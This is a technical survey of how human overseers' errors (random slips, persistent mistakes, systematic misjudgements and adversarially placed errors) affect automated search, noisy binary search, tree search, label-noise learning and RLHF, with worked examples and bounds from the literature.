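# Systematic and random errors in human supervision of automated search

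## What counts as an overseer's error, and when is it random?

In human supervision of automated search, a program looks through a large set of candidates (documents, designs, proofs, possible behaviours of an AI model) while a person, the overseer, answers questions that steer the search or filter its results. Each question is called a query, such as "is this candidate acceptable?" or "which of these two is better?" The program can go through far more candidates than anyone could read, and the overseer supplies judgement that the program lacks. Overseers make mistakes, and the damage depends on the pattern of those mistakes as well as their number. Analyses usually assume a mild pattern, in which each mistake is an independent slip.

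### The supervision loop

The search proposes a candidate or a pair of candidates, and the overseer answers a query about the proposal. Based on the answer, the search discards some of the remaining candidates, branches towards ones that resemble what the overseer liked, or stops. Unless it stops, it proposes again.

Screening documents is an everyday case. Medical researchers writing a systematic review, a summary of every study on a question, may start with thousands of titles and abstracts, of which only a few per cent belong in the review. *ASReview LAB v.2* (de Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that helps with this. The program trains a classifier on the records reviewers have already labelled, ranks the unread records by predicted relevance and shows the reviewer the top-ranked one. After the reviewer marks it relevant or not relevant, the program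 retrains the classifier and updates the ranking. One possible stopping rule ends the search after 100 irrelevant records in a row. The developers call the reviewer the "oracle", a computer science term for a source whose answers a program takes as given.

Wrongly labelling a paper "not relevant" misplaces that paper, trains the classifier to rank similar papers lower, and lets the count towards 100 continue when it should have reset to zero. When several experts share a project, the software gives each record to only one of them, so there is no second label to compare with the first.

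In AI the best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same request. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Training then searches for versions of the language model whose answers the reward model scores highly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants saw two responses side by side and rated them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Raters see only a small fraction of the answers produced during the search. The reward model scores the rest, and its scores include any mistakes it has learned from the ratings.

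### The overseer as a function

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the overseer as a function H: X → ΔY. Here X is the set of possible questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. So the function returns the chances of each answer, and asking the overseer means drawing once from them. Write c(x) for the correct answer to question x. The error rate on that question is then

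e(x) = Pr[H(x) ≠ c(x)],

the probability that the overseer answers x wrongly when asked it afresh. The mean of e(x) over some mix of questions is the average error rate, which is the number people usually quote.

This set-up assumes that a correct answer, c(x), exists. That assumption is fairly safe for "does this paper report a randomised trial?" but much less safe for "which answer is better?", where the correct answer can only mean something like what the rater would say after careful thought. The set-up also assumes that the reviewer's answer depends only on the question, so it doesn't account for tiredness unless x includes the reviewer's state.

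The function also doesn't specify whether the answer to a repeated question is a new random draw. Theorists settle this by assumption. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies searches that halve the remaining possibilities with each answer. It calls e(x) the noise level of a query, requires it to stay below one half for every query, and treats each repeat of a question as an independent draw. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) uses a stricter version, in which every answer, repeated or not, is wrong with the same fixed probability below one half. In the strict sense, a random error is a mistake of this kind.

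### Five kinds of error

Measurement science divides error more simply, into two kinds. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Systematic error is the component that stays constant or varies predictably, as with a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. For an overseer, this second category combines mistakes that recur when the same question is asked again with mistakes that could have been predicted from something about the question. A mistake can have either property without the other.

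*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) models a test with an uncertain outcome as giving a random result the first time and the same result on every repetition. People can behave this way too. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) points out that non-experts doing paid online tasks often answer from the same source, such as the first search result. Repeating the question then sends them to the same page.

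| Kind of error | How the mistakes arise | Does asking again help? | Does the question predict the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A new, independent slip each time, equally likely on every question | Yes | No |
| Persistent, randomly placed | Chance settles once which questions the overseer gets wrong, and the answers then stay put | No | No, and a mistake on one question is no warning about similar ones |
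| Systematic | The overseer misjudges a whole type of question | No, and a similar question brings the same mistake | Yes, for anyone who knows the type |
| Placed by an adversary | Someone who gains from wrong answers chooses where they fall, within some budget | Only if the repeats exhaust the budget | Not from the question alone; the adversary's aims are a better guide |
| Correlated in time | Mistakes come in runs, through fatigue, haste or the influence of the previous case | Not during the run, but possibly after it | No; the moment of asking is a better guide |

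Learning theory classifies errors slightly differently, by what the probability of a wrong label may depend on. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys these options. Under random classification noise, the probability is the same for every question. Under class-conditional noise, it depends on the true answer, as it would for a reviewer who is more likely to exclude a relevant paper than to include an irrelevant one. Under Massart noise, it can vary from question to question but must stay under a common ceiling that is below one half.

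That ceiling determines whether repetition helps. If e(x) is 0.4 on some hard question, the majority of independent repeats still tends toward the right answer, but more slowly than on an easier question. If e(x) is 0.6, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more votes raises that error rate. So even if an overseer's answers vary from day to day, repetition won't correct them on questions where the wrong answer is more likely.

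The harm an adversary can do depends on whether chance or the adversary selects which labels can be corrupted. Diochnos shows that when chance selects them, a learner that fits the labels as closely as it can will tolerate a corruption rate arbitrarily close to one half, given enough data and a known bound on the corruption. In one worked example where the adversary chooses, corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces the learner's error up to at least ε. For a target error of 10%, that is a little over 5% of the labels.

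### Same error rate, different results

Two overseers, Ana and Ben, are each wrong 10% of the time. Ana errs at random, so her e(x) is 0.1 on every question, independently each time she is asked. Ben is always wrong on a fixed tenth of the questions and always right on the rest, so his e(x) is either 1 or 0. The search asks every question three times and uses the majority answer.

Ana's majority is wrong when two or three of her answers are:

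3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

Taking the majority of three answers cuts Ana's error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Ben gives the same answer all three times, so his majority is wrong on the same 10% of questions as before. Five answers would cut Ana's error rate to 0.9% and leave Ben's unchanged.

Lyons set out the arithmetic for Ana's case in 1962, for computers that triplicate each module and take a vote on the outputs, and explicitly assumed that the three modules fail independently. There is less reason to assume independence for three answers from one person than for three circuits. The same problem affects more ambitious proposals for supervising AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones may not work, because they lack a good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

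Asking each question once and counting the mistakes cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. Asking each question twice would quickly distinguish them, because Ana gives the same answer both times in 82% of cases and Ben always does. Ben is more consistent, but repeating the questions cannot fix his mistakes.

### The benefit of oversight

The benefit of oversight is how much better the final result is, by the true standard, than the result of the same search without the overseer. With Q for the true quality of a result,

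benefit = E[Q(search with overseer)] − E[Q(search without overseer)].

Q has to come from somewhere other than the overseer's own approval, because Ben approves of all of Ben's mistakes.

Suppose the program alone would get 80% of decisions right, and Q is the share of correct decisions. With one answer per question, Ana and Ben each add 10 percentage points, and their average error rate is enough to calculate this benefit. When each question is decided by a majority of three answers, Ana's benefit rises to 17.2 points while Ben's stays at 10. Someone who knew only the 10% error rate and assumed the errors were random would credit Ben with 17.2 points too. These figures assume that the mix of questions stays the same. If the search drifts towards the tenth of questions Ben gets wrong, so that the induced distribution of questions no longer resembles the natural one on which he scored 90%,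 he may do more harm than good.

The claim to test is therefore that an analysis which replaces the real errors with random ones tends to overstate the benefit of oversight. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a search needs ten correct answers, all to questions of one type, so that Ben gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. He succeeds 90% of the time. Ana succeeds 35% of the time if she answers each question once, and 75% if the search uses the majority of three answers. Ben's clustered errors do less harm here than Ana's random ones, but with enough answers per question Ana does better, reaching 99% with nine.

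Simulation results are also mixed. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared mistakes spread evenly over the examples with mistakes concentrated on hard ones, at the same average rate. It measured how much a program gains by requesting labels for the examples it is least sure about instead of choosing at random. On breast cancer data, concentrated mistakes cut that gain by 0.84 to 1.26 percentage points more than evenly spread ones did at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, no additional loss remained significant after statistical correction. However, the simulated errors were fairly mild, because no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label.

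### Real overseers are mixtures

Every overseer makes both random and systematic errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes labels from crowds of online workers as containing both random slips, which are probably easy to fix, and errors on items that people find hard, which are not.

The chatbot study allows a rough estimate of random error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that when ten of its participants judged comparisons again after three days, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. If independent slips at a single rate e caused all the disagreement, then e² + (1 − e)² = 0.68, which gives an error rate of 20%. For comparisons where the participant had first called one response only slightly better, agreement was 17 out of 29, and the same calculation gives about 29%. The samples are small, and some people may have changed their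 minds, but random errors still seem more likely on some questions than on others. The calculation also misses mistakes like Ben's, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer would choose the same response both times.

Evidence from larger collections is mixed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how the same annotator scored similar prompts in two datasets of human ratings, and found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. This is evidence against purely systematic error, which would give similar prompts the same wrong score. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, found frequent errors that ran in the same direction throughout the collection, because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. Models trained on the labels learned the wrong convention and were confident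 in it, so automatic methods could not find the bad labels and only human review could establish the error rate.

Document screeners happen to err about as often as Ana and Ben. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined 25 medical reviews in which two people had independently judged every abstract. They counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies, and found an error rate of 10.76%. The rate ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care, but each of those fields had only two or three reviews. The figure doesn't separate random slips from systematic misjudgements. It also misses cases where both reviewers wrongly rejected an abstract, because the paper then never reached the final list and both decisions were counted as correct.

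## What does theory promise when errors are random?

An error rate of about 10%, like that of the abstract screeners, does little harm to a search if each mistake is an independent slip. Theorists have studied searches with overseers who err this way since the 1960s. For binary search, the standard test case, they can now calculate almost exactly how many queries these errors add.

### Halving a list

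Suppose a content filter has a million possible settings, ordered from strictest to most lenient, and a program is searching for the first one that is too lenient. The overseer looks at a sample of what one setting lets through and says whether that setting is too lenient. If the answers are always right, the program can ask about the middle setting, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat with what remains. Twenty answers are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Without the overseer, the program would have to run some final test on the settings one at a time, up to a million of them.

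After one wrong answer, halving discards the half that contains the target and never returns to it. Ana, the overseer who errs independently on 10% of queries, gives 20 right answers in a row only 12% of the time.

### Asking again and taking the majority

The simplest repair is to ask each question k times and follow the majority. Write p for the error rate when it is the same on every question. On average a share p of the k answers will be wrong, and the majority fails only if that share reaches one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, then gives

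Pr[majority wrong] ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).

For Ana the exponent is −0.32k, so about seven more answers divide the bound by ten. The whole search has at most a 1% chance of failure if each of the 20 questions fails at most 0.05% of the time. Using the bound, this takes 24 repeats of each question, but the exact binomial calculation shows that 11 are enough, for a total of 220 queries.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, took this method as their baseline. To keep the probability of failure to at most Q, a procedure that needs d correct answers must collect on the order of d log(d/Q) noisy ones. The logarithm arises because a longer procedure has more chances to go wrong, so each answer has to be more reliable.

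A fixed number of repeats wastes queries on questions where the first few answers agree. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a well-known improvement that keeps a running probability for each side and stops when one side is likely enough. Each of Ana's answers multiplies the odds of the side it favours by (1 − p)/p, which is 9. The program can stop once one side leads by four answers, at odds of 6,561 to 1. That takes about five queries per question on average, or 100 for the whole search.

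### Checking the position and backing up

Feige and colleagues found a way to search without making every answer so reliable. Their method lets the program take wrong turns and notice them later. It treats the halving search as a tree in which the top node stands for the whole list, each node below for half of its parent's interval, and each leaf for a single position. A chain of extra nodes, all standing for the same position, hangs from every leaf. At each node the program follows the same routine:

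1. It asks two questions, one about each end of the node's interval, to check that the target lies inside.
2. If either answer puts the target outside, the program treats this as a sign of an earlier mistake and goes back up to the parent.
3. If both answers put the target inside, the program asks about the middle and moves down into the half that the answer indicates. On a chain there is no middle to ask about, so it moves one node further along.

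The program stops after a fixed number of rounds, on the order of log(n/Q) for a list of n items, and returns the position of the node it has reached.

From any node, exactly one move leads towards the right chain. If the program makes that move with probability at least 2/3, right moves outnumber wrong ones by a growing margin, and after enough rounds the program is almost certainly on the right chain. A false alarm in the check does little harm, since it only sends the program up one node. Ana doesn't need to be asked any question twice, because all three of her answers are right 73% of the time, which is above 2/3. A less accurate overseer would have to answer each question a few times, but the number of repeats depends only on the error rate, not the length of the list.

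On a list of a million items, the saving is small. Right moves outnumber wrong ones by an average of 0.46 per round, so covering 20 levels takes about 44 rounds, or 131 queries, and the program then needs more rounds to make a wrong result unlikely. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) notes that the number of queries is the logarithm multiplied by a large constant. The method's advantage over majority voting appears on much longer lists.

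The same idea works for picking the best of n candidates through pairwise comparisons. Repeating every comparison often enough takes on the order of n log(n/Q) queries, and Feige and colleagues reduced this to n log(1/Q). One of their methods resembles a knockout tournament in which each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second and five in the third. Most candidates are eliminated after few comparisons, and the repeats go to the few that remain.

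Other tasks require the extra logarithmic factor. Deciding whether a pile of n documents contains at least one relevant document takes on the order of n noisy queries, but deciding whether the number of relevant documents is odd takes on the order of n log n. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) links the difference to total influence, the number of single facts that would each flip the verdict if changed, averaged over all possible inputs. It proves that a verdict with total influence I needs at least on the order of I log I noisy queries. Changing the relevance of any one document always flips the odd-or-even verdict, so that verdict has the largest possible total influence, n, and the bound becomes n log n.

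Even then, the number of queries can be modest. In a 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues gave a near-exact formula for the number needed to decide whether at least k of n items qualify. With Ana answering and a 1% chance of failure, deciding whether at least 10 of 1,000 abstracts belong in the review would take about 3,900 queries, or four per abstract.

### What one noisy answer is worth

How few queries could any method get away with? Naming one item out of n takes log₂ n bits of information, about 20 for a million. A reliable yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and an answer that is wrong with probability p supplies at most

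I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is also the capacity of a telegraph line that flips each signal with probability p. The capacity is one bit when p = 0 and zero when p = 1/2, because the overseer's answers are then no better than coin tosses. At p = 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half of the information in each answer.

Gu and Xu proved that a noisy binary search with failure probability δ needs

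(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

queries on average, up to a factor that tends to one as the list grows. They also gave an algorithm that achieves it. The first part pays for finding the position. The second pays for being sure of it, and carries a factor of 2 because the program has to confirm that the target lies above one neighbour and below the other.

For a million items, p = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, finding the position takes 19.9/0.53, or about 38 queries. The factor 1 − δ reduces this by less than half a query. Confirmation takes about 5 more. Ana's mistakes therefore raise the total from 20 queries to roughly 43, which is still far fewer than a million.

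The figure of 43 omits terms that matter less as lists get longer, but they may still matter for a list of a million. *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, by Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, gives a bound that includes them, (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/I(p), for a target equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Here, it guarantees an average of at most 56 queries.

Their algorithm gives every position a weight and asks about a point that splits the total weight roughly in half. After each of Ana's answers, every position that fits the answer becomes nine times heavier relative to the rest. A mistake makes the true position lighter until later answers restore its weight. The main difference from plain halving is that the algorithm never discards a position.

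Dereniowski and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim. The answers in a noisy search are independent of one another, but each question depends on the earlier answers. Ben-Or and Hassidim sorted the questions by position and ignored the order in which the algorithm had asked them, so the independence their proof relied on no longer held.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues extend these results from sorted lists to any connected network of items. The overseer looks at one item and either accepts it or points to a neighbour closer to the target. With perfect answers, log₂ n questions are still enough, and with noisy answers, the leading term in the number of questions is still log₂ n / I(p). Their model lets an adversary choose each wrong answer, as long as chance alone decides when an answer is wrong.

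### Walking towards a goal

Many searches have no list to halve, so the program builds a solution step by step and backs out of dead ends, as in a maze. In *Learning to Search via Retrospective Imitation*, Song, Lanka and colleagues (2018) trained programs to make such choices in mazes and route-planning problems, and calculated the effect of mistakes in a simplified version. There, the goal starts N correct steps away. Each step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a wrong step takes the program one step further from the goal.

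On average each step then brings the program (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e closer, so the expected length of the search is

N / (1 − 2e).

At an error rate of 10% the search takes 1.25N steps on average, and at 40% it takes 5N. Song and colleagues also show that searches much longer than the average are exponentially rare. If an overseer chooses the steps, even a fairly unreliable one gets the program to its goal, but it takes more steps.

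The formula holds only when e is below 0.5. When e is exactly 0.5, the program still reaches the goal eventually, but the expected time is infinite. When e is 0.6, the program tends to move away from the goal, and its chance of ever reaching a goal 20 steps away is (0.4/0.6)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000.

### Learning from flipped labels

In document screening and RLHF, the overseer's answers also serve as training labels. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed learning under random classification noise, where each label is flipped with probability p below one half.

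Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by studying travellers whose luggage has already been searched. The official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, and perfect labels, 54 travellers are enough, and the official can pick any rule that fits all of them.

With flipped labels there may be no rule that fits every case, so the official picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Take a rule that is truly wrong on a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong, which gives

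d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share p of the labels. The worse a rule is, the more labels it disagrees with, so random flips don't change the ranking of the rules.

Random errors shrink the gaps between rules' rates of disagreement with the labels. With perfect labels, a rule that is wrong on 20% of travellers disagrees with 20% of the labels and the correct rule with none. If chance flips 10% of the labels, the rates are 26% and 10%. If it flips 40%, they are 44% and 40%, which are hard to tell apart in a small sample. Flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p. The number of examples needed to separate two rates grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the official needs on the order of 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, which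 generalises a later bound of Laird's, gives the same inverse-square dependence.

The official doesn't need to know p beforehand. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate p, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates the overseer's error rate without anyone checking the labels against the truth. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, even for simple kinds of rule. Angluin and Laird gave a fast method for one important class of rules.

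The table compares the three query counts. The search column uses Gu and Xu's formula for a million items and a 1% chance of failure, and the last column gives only the order of magnitude.

| Error rate | Queries to find one item in a million | Steps to reach a goal N steps away | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | N | 1 |
| 10% | 43 | 1.25N | 1.6 |
| 20% | 83 | 1.7N | 2.8 |
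| 30% | 195 | 2.5N | 6.3 |
| 40% | 800 | 5N | 25 |

### What the results assume

All of these guarantees require errors to be independent from one answer to the next. Gu and Xu include this independence in their definition of a noisy comparison. Majority voting depends on it, and so do the methods that update odds, because they treat each answer as new evidence. If Ben gives the same wrong answer three times, an algorithm built for Ana ends up with odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the wrong side. Boczkowski, Feige and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice*, study searches in which faulty advice stays faulty.

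Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, reanalysed the backtracking walk for errors that are neither fully independent nor fixed and can come in runs. In this model a run of wrong answers may be completely predictable from what came before, provided the answers as a whole contain enough randomness. When their randomness is well above a threshold, Xu's bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to the depth of the target in the tree, much as it does for independent errors. At the threshold, the bound grows with the cube of the depth, so doubling the depth can multiply it by eight. Below the threshold, Xu gives no guarantee. Ben's mistakes never change, so the model does not cover them.

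The error rate also has to stay below one half on every question, not just on average. The rate can vary between questions for the backtracking walk, as long as each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half. Angluin and Laird show with two items how an average can mislead. Item a makes up 10% of cases and item b 90%, and the correct rule accepts both. The overseer is wrong 60% of the time on a and 48% of the time on b, which averages 49.2%. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that accepts only b disagrees with 47.2%, so with enough data the program will choose that rule.

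Binary search makes this condition hard to meet because it closes in on the boundary, where neighbouring settings look almost the same. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) analyses a search in which the chance of a "too lenient" answer rises gradually along the list, so answers near the target may be little better than coin flips. The search then takes on the order of log n / ε² queries, and finds only a setting where that chance is within ε of the desired value, such as one half. If the overseer is too tolerant, that setting will be too lenient.

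The last shared assumption is that the error rate does not depend on where the search goes. For labels, a varying error rate can change the ranking of imperfect rules even when it stays below one half everywhere. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10% of cases, which are so easy that the overseer never errs on them, and another is wrong on 15% of cases, which are so hard that the overseer errs on 40% of them. The first rule's mistakes add 10 percentage points to its rate of disagreement with the overseer's labels, while the second's add 3, so the worse rule looks better.

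For a walk the effect can be much larger. If the goal is 20 steps away and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time on the first 15 steps and 60% of the time on the last five, the program needs about 117 steps on average, because it keeps moving back from the last five and having to repeat them. With the same errors spread evenly over the 20 steps, the error rate would be 22.5% and the search would take 36 steps. Someone who measured the overseer only on the first 15 steps would predict 25.

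## What happens when asking again brings the same wrong answer?

Ben repeats the same wrong answer whenever he is asked the same question again, so methods that work for Ana can fail with him, even if the questions he gets wrong were picked at random. The damage can be close to nothing when the search is over an ordered list, and enormous when it is over a tree with many branches.

### Pointers that never change

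In *Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice*, Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh (2016) studied a program that looks for a goal in a tree, a branching network without loops. Every node holds a pointer to one of its neighbours, and most pointers lead one step closer to the goal. Each node has probability q of being faulty, independently of the others. A faulty node points to a neighbour picked at random, which may happen to be the right one. Looking at a node again always shows the same pointer. The program recognises the goal on reaching it. In a supervised search, a node could be a draft design, and its pointer could be the overseer's answer to "which of these changes should come next?"

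The model grew out of research on ants. A group carrying a large piece of food home follows scent marks on the ground, but some marked routes are passable only without a load, so the marks lead the group into dead ends.

The simplest tree is a star, a hub joined to n end points. Suppose there are 1,000 end points, one of them is the goal, and q is 10%. If every look at the hub drew a new pointer, the program could try the end point indicated, then go back and look again, and would need 1.1 attempts on average. With a fixed pointer, the first attempt still succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases the pointer is uninformative and looking again doesn't help, so the program has to try about 500 end points. The average is therefore 51 attempts. With 2,000 end points it would be 101, while the average for redrawn pointers would stay at 1.1. The average number of queries is constant in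 n if the program can draw new advice and on the order of n if it cannot.

### A threshold for the error rate

A deeper tree contains many such hubs, but it also lets the program detect mistakes. If a faulty pointer sends it down a wrong branch, most of the nodes it visits there will point back. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the error rate and on the branching number D, the number of neighbours each node has.

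Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh found a threshold at roughly q = 1/√D, which is about 10% when D = 100. Below the threshold, the average number of moves to reach a goal d steps away is on the order of d√D, so twice the depth takes about twice as long. Above it, the average grows exponentially with d whatever method the program uses. If the pointers were redrawn at each look, there would be no such threshold, because at any q below one the right neighbour would come up more often than any other, and the program could find it by looking often enough.

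These thresholds leave out constant factors. For D = 100, the proof that search can be efficient covers error rates up to about 5%, and the proof that it must be exponential starts just above 10%. The two limits meet only as D becomes very large.

Below the threshold, the efficient method combines evidence from different nodes instead of asking the same node repeatedly. The program tracks the unexplored nodes adjacent to those it has visited and always goes to the most promising one. Between two candidates at the same depth, it prefers the one favoured by more of the pointers on the path between them. It prefers a deeper candidate only if that candidate's surplus of pointers exceeds about two thirds of the difference in depth. Without some such handicap for depth, the method can fail badly. If the goal is one step from the start and every other branch is long, leaves at the ends of the long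 branches can collect more pointers than the goal because more nodes lie on the way to them.

### Counting the wrong leaves

The argument that the search needs exponentially many queries starts by giving the program more help than it would really have. The goal is equally likely to be at any of the leaves, the end points of the tree, and the program is given all the other nodes' pointers without having to query them. Its best strategy is then to try the leaves in order of how many pointers lead towards them, starting with the most, so it uses a query on every wrong leaf that has more pointers leading towards it than the right one.

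Consider a wrong leaf whose route separates from the right one at the very start. Pointers elsewhere in the tree favour both leaves equally, so only the roughly 2d nodes on the path between the two can decide which comes first. The wrong leaf can come out ahead if all of these nodes are faulty, which has a probability of about q²ᵈ. There are about (D − 1)ᵈ leaves in this position, so the expected number of wrong leaves ahead of the right one is roughly

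(D − 1)ᵈ × q²ᵈ = ((D − 1)q²)ᵈ.

The expected number of wrong leaves ahead of the right one shrinks as the tree gets deeper if (D − 1)q² is below one, and grows exponentially if it is above one, which happens when q exceeds 1/√(D − 1). With D = 100 and a goal ten steps away, the expected number is 0.0000009 at an error rate of 5% and about 950,000 at 20%.

In a later version, Boczkowski and colleagues tightened the argument into an exact lower bound. At an error rate of 20%, the program needs an average of at least 480,000 queries to reach a goal ten steps away, and at least about 450 billion to reach one 20 steps away. With perfect pointers, it could follow them to the goal in ten or 20 steps.

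### When an adversary picks the wrong answers

In the semi-adversarial version of the model, nodes are still faulty at random, but an adversary chooses the answer each node will give if it is faulty. The adversary must choose before knowing which nodes are faulty. This lowers the threshold from roughly 1/√D to roughly 1/D.

The adversary makes every faulty node point back to the start. When faulty pointers are random, a wrong leaf remains a serious candidate only if its own route is faulty too, because sound nodes on that route would point back and show that the leaf is wrong. The search therefore becomes long only when both the right route and a wrong one are faulty, which is why q appears squared in the formula. Against the adversary, only the right route has to be faulty. If all d nodes on it are faulty, every pointer in the tree leads back to the start and all the leaves look alike. This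 happens with probability qᵈ, and the program must then search about half of roughly Dᵈ leaves. The average number of leaves searched is on the order of (qD)ᵈ, which grows exponentially with d once q exceeds about 1/D.

| Neighbours per node (D) | Threshold if faulty pointers are random, about 1/√D | Threshold if an adversary chooses them, about 1/D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% |
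| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |

The figures in the table again ignore constant factors. For D = 100 and a goal ten steps away, an error rate of 5% is below the first threshold and above the second, and the adversary can push the average to about 4.5 million queries. At much lower error rates, a very simple program is enough even against this adversary. If q is below 1/(10D), which is 0.1% for D = 100, a program that follows the pointer 70% of the time and otherwise moves at random needs fewer than 100d steps on average.

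A person choosing among 100 options is unlikely to spread wrong answers evenly over the other 99, since some wrong options look much better than others. So the stricter threshold is safer to plan with, even when nobody intends harm. Both thresholds also fall as the number of options rises, so an overseer who errs 10% of the time may be good enough for choices among four options but not among 100.

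### Averages and typical searches

All of these thresholds concern the average number of queries, which a few extremely long searches can dominate. The lower bound of 480,000 queries comes entirely from searches where all ten nodes on the route are faulty. This happens in about one search in ten million, and those searches take an average of at least 4.7 trillion queries. The adversary's 4.5 million comes from even rarer events, which occur about once in ten trillion searches.

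A program that may fail with some small probability δ can therefore do far better. *Navigating in Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice* (2021) gives the result for moves, and *The Query Complexity of Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Feige and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for queries. If the error rate is q = 1/D^ε, so that a small ε means a high error rate, the number of moves needed is d/δ raised to a power on the order of 1/ε. This is polynomial in the depth even at error rates where the average number of moves is exponential. The result also holds against a stronger adversary, who sees where all the faults are before choosing the advice at the faulty nodes. However, the proof requires D to be very large when ε is small.

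The program explores a node only if most of the nodes just before it point towards it. The longest unbroken stretch of faulty nodes on the way to the goal then determines how much the program has to search. Inside that stretch no node points the right way, so the program has to search much of a small subtree before it finds correct pointers again. Long stretches are rare, so the subtree usually stays manageable.

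Most randomised programs can deal with a rare, very slow run by stopping and starting again with new random numbers. That doesn't work here because the randomness is in the overseer's mistakes, which are the same when the search restarts. The program can stop after a fixed number of queries, but some goals will then remain unreachable with that overseer.

### Asking a different question instead

On an ordered list, permanent mistakes barely slow the search if they are independent of one another. Boczkowski and colleagues adapt the weighted version of binary search by setting a position's weight to zero once the program has asked about it, so the program never asks the same question twice. There is always another position close to the middle, and its answer is just as informative. The average number of queries is still about log₂ n / I(p), where I(p) is the information in one answer, as it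 is with independent slips.

This result depends on the program recognising the target when it asks about it. Using the answers alone, the program could not reliably tell a target from its neighbour. In the content-filter example, suppose the first setting that is too lenient is either number 500,000 or number 500,001. The correct answers are the same in both cases, except to the question "is setting 500,000 too lenient?" If Ben is wrong about that one, the program cannot discover his error by asking any other question.

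Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, study the same approach in a more general setting. In their example, a doctor runs medical tests to choose a treatment, and repeating a test gives the same result. A single contrary result makes their method give a possible cause less weight but never rule it out. The method then chooses the test that should best separate causes calling for different treatments. For yes-or-no tests with independent errors, the number of tests it needs is within logarithmic factors of the number the best possible strategy needs to meet a somewhat stricter error target. Some risk of a wrong treatment remains even after the doctor has run every test.

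Switching questions works only if the overseer has a new chance of answering correctly. An overseer whose mistakes depend on the question's content will probably misjudge neighbouring filter settings in the same way.

### Putting items in order

Permanent mistakes do more damage when the program has to rank all the candidates. Suppose an overseer compares designs in pairs, each pair has the same small chance of a wrong verdict, and asking about a pair again brings the same verdict. If asking again brought a new verdict, the program could recover the exact order with high probability. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that when verdicts are permanent, no method can do this with even a fixed positive chance of success.

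The difficulty comes from designs next to each other in the true order. The 17th and 18th best designs both lose to the same 16 designs and beat the same remaining ones, so only a direct comparison can tell them apart, and it is wrong with probability p. Among 1,000 designs there are 999 such pairs. If p is 10%, even the best method will put about 100 of them in the wrong order on average.

An approximate order is still possible. Geissmann and colleagues measure its quality by dislocation, the number of places between an item's position in the result and its true rank. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, their algorithm sorts n items so that the largest dislocation is at most on the order of log n and the total is at most on the order of n, which keeps the average dislocation within a constant. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor.

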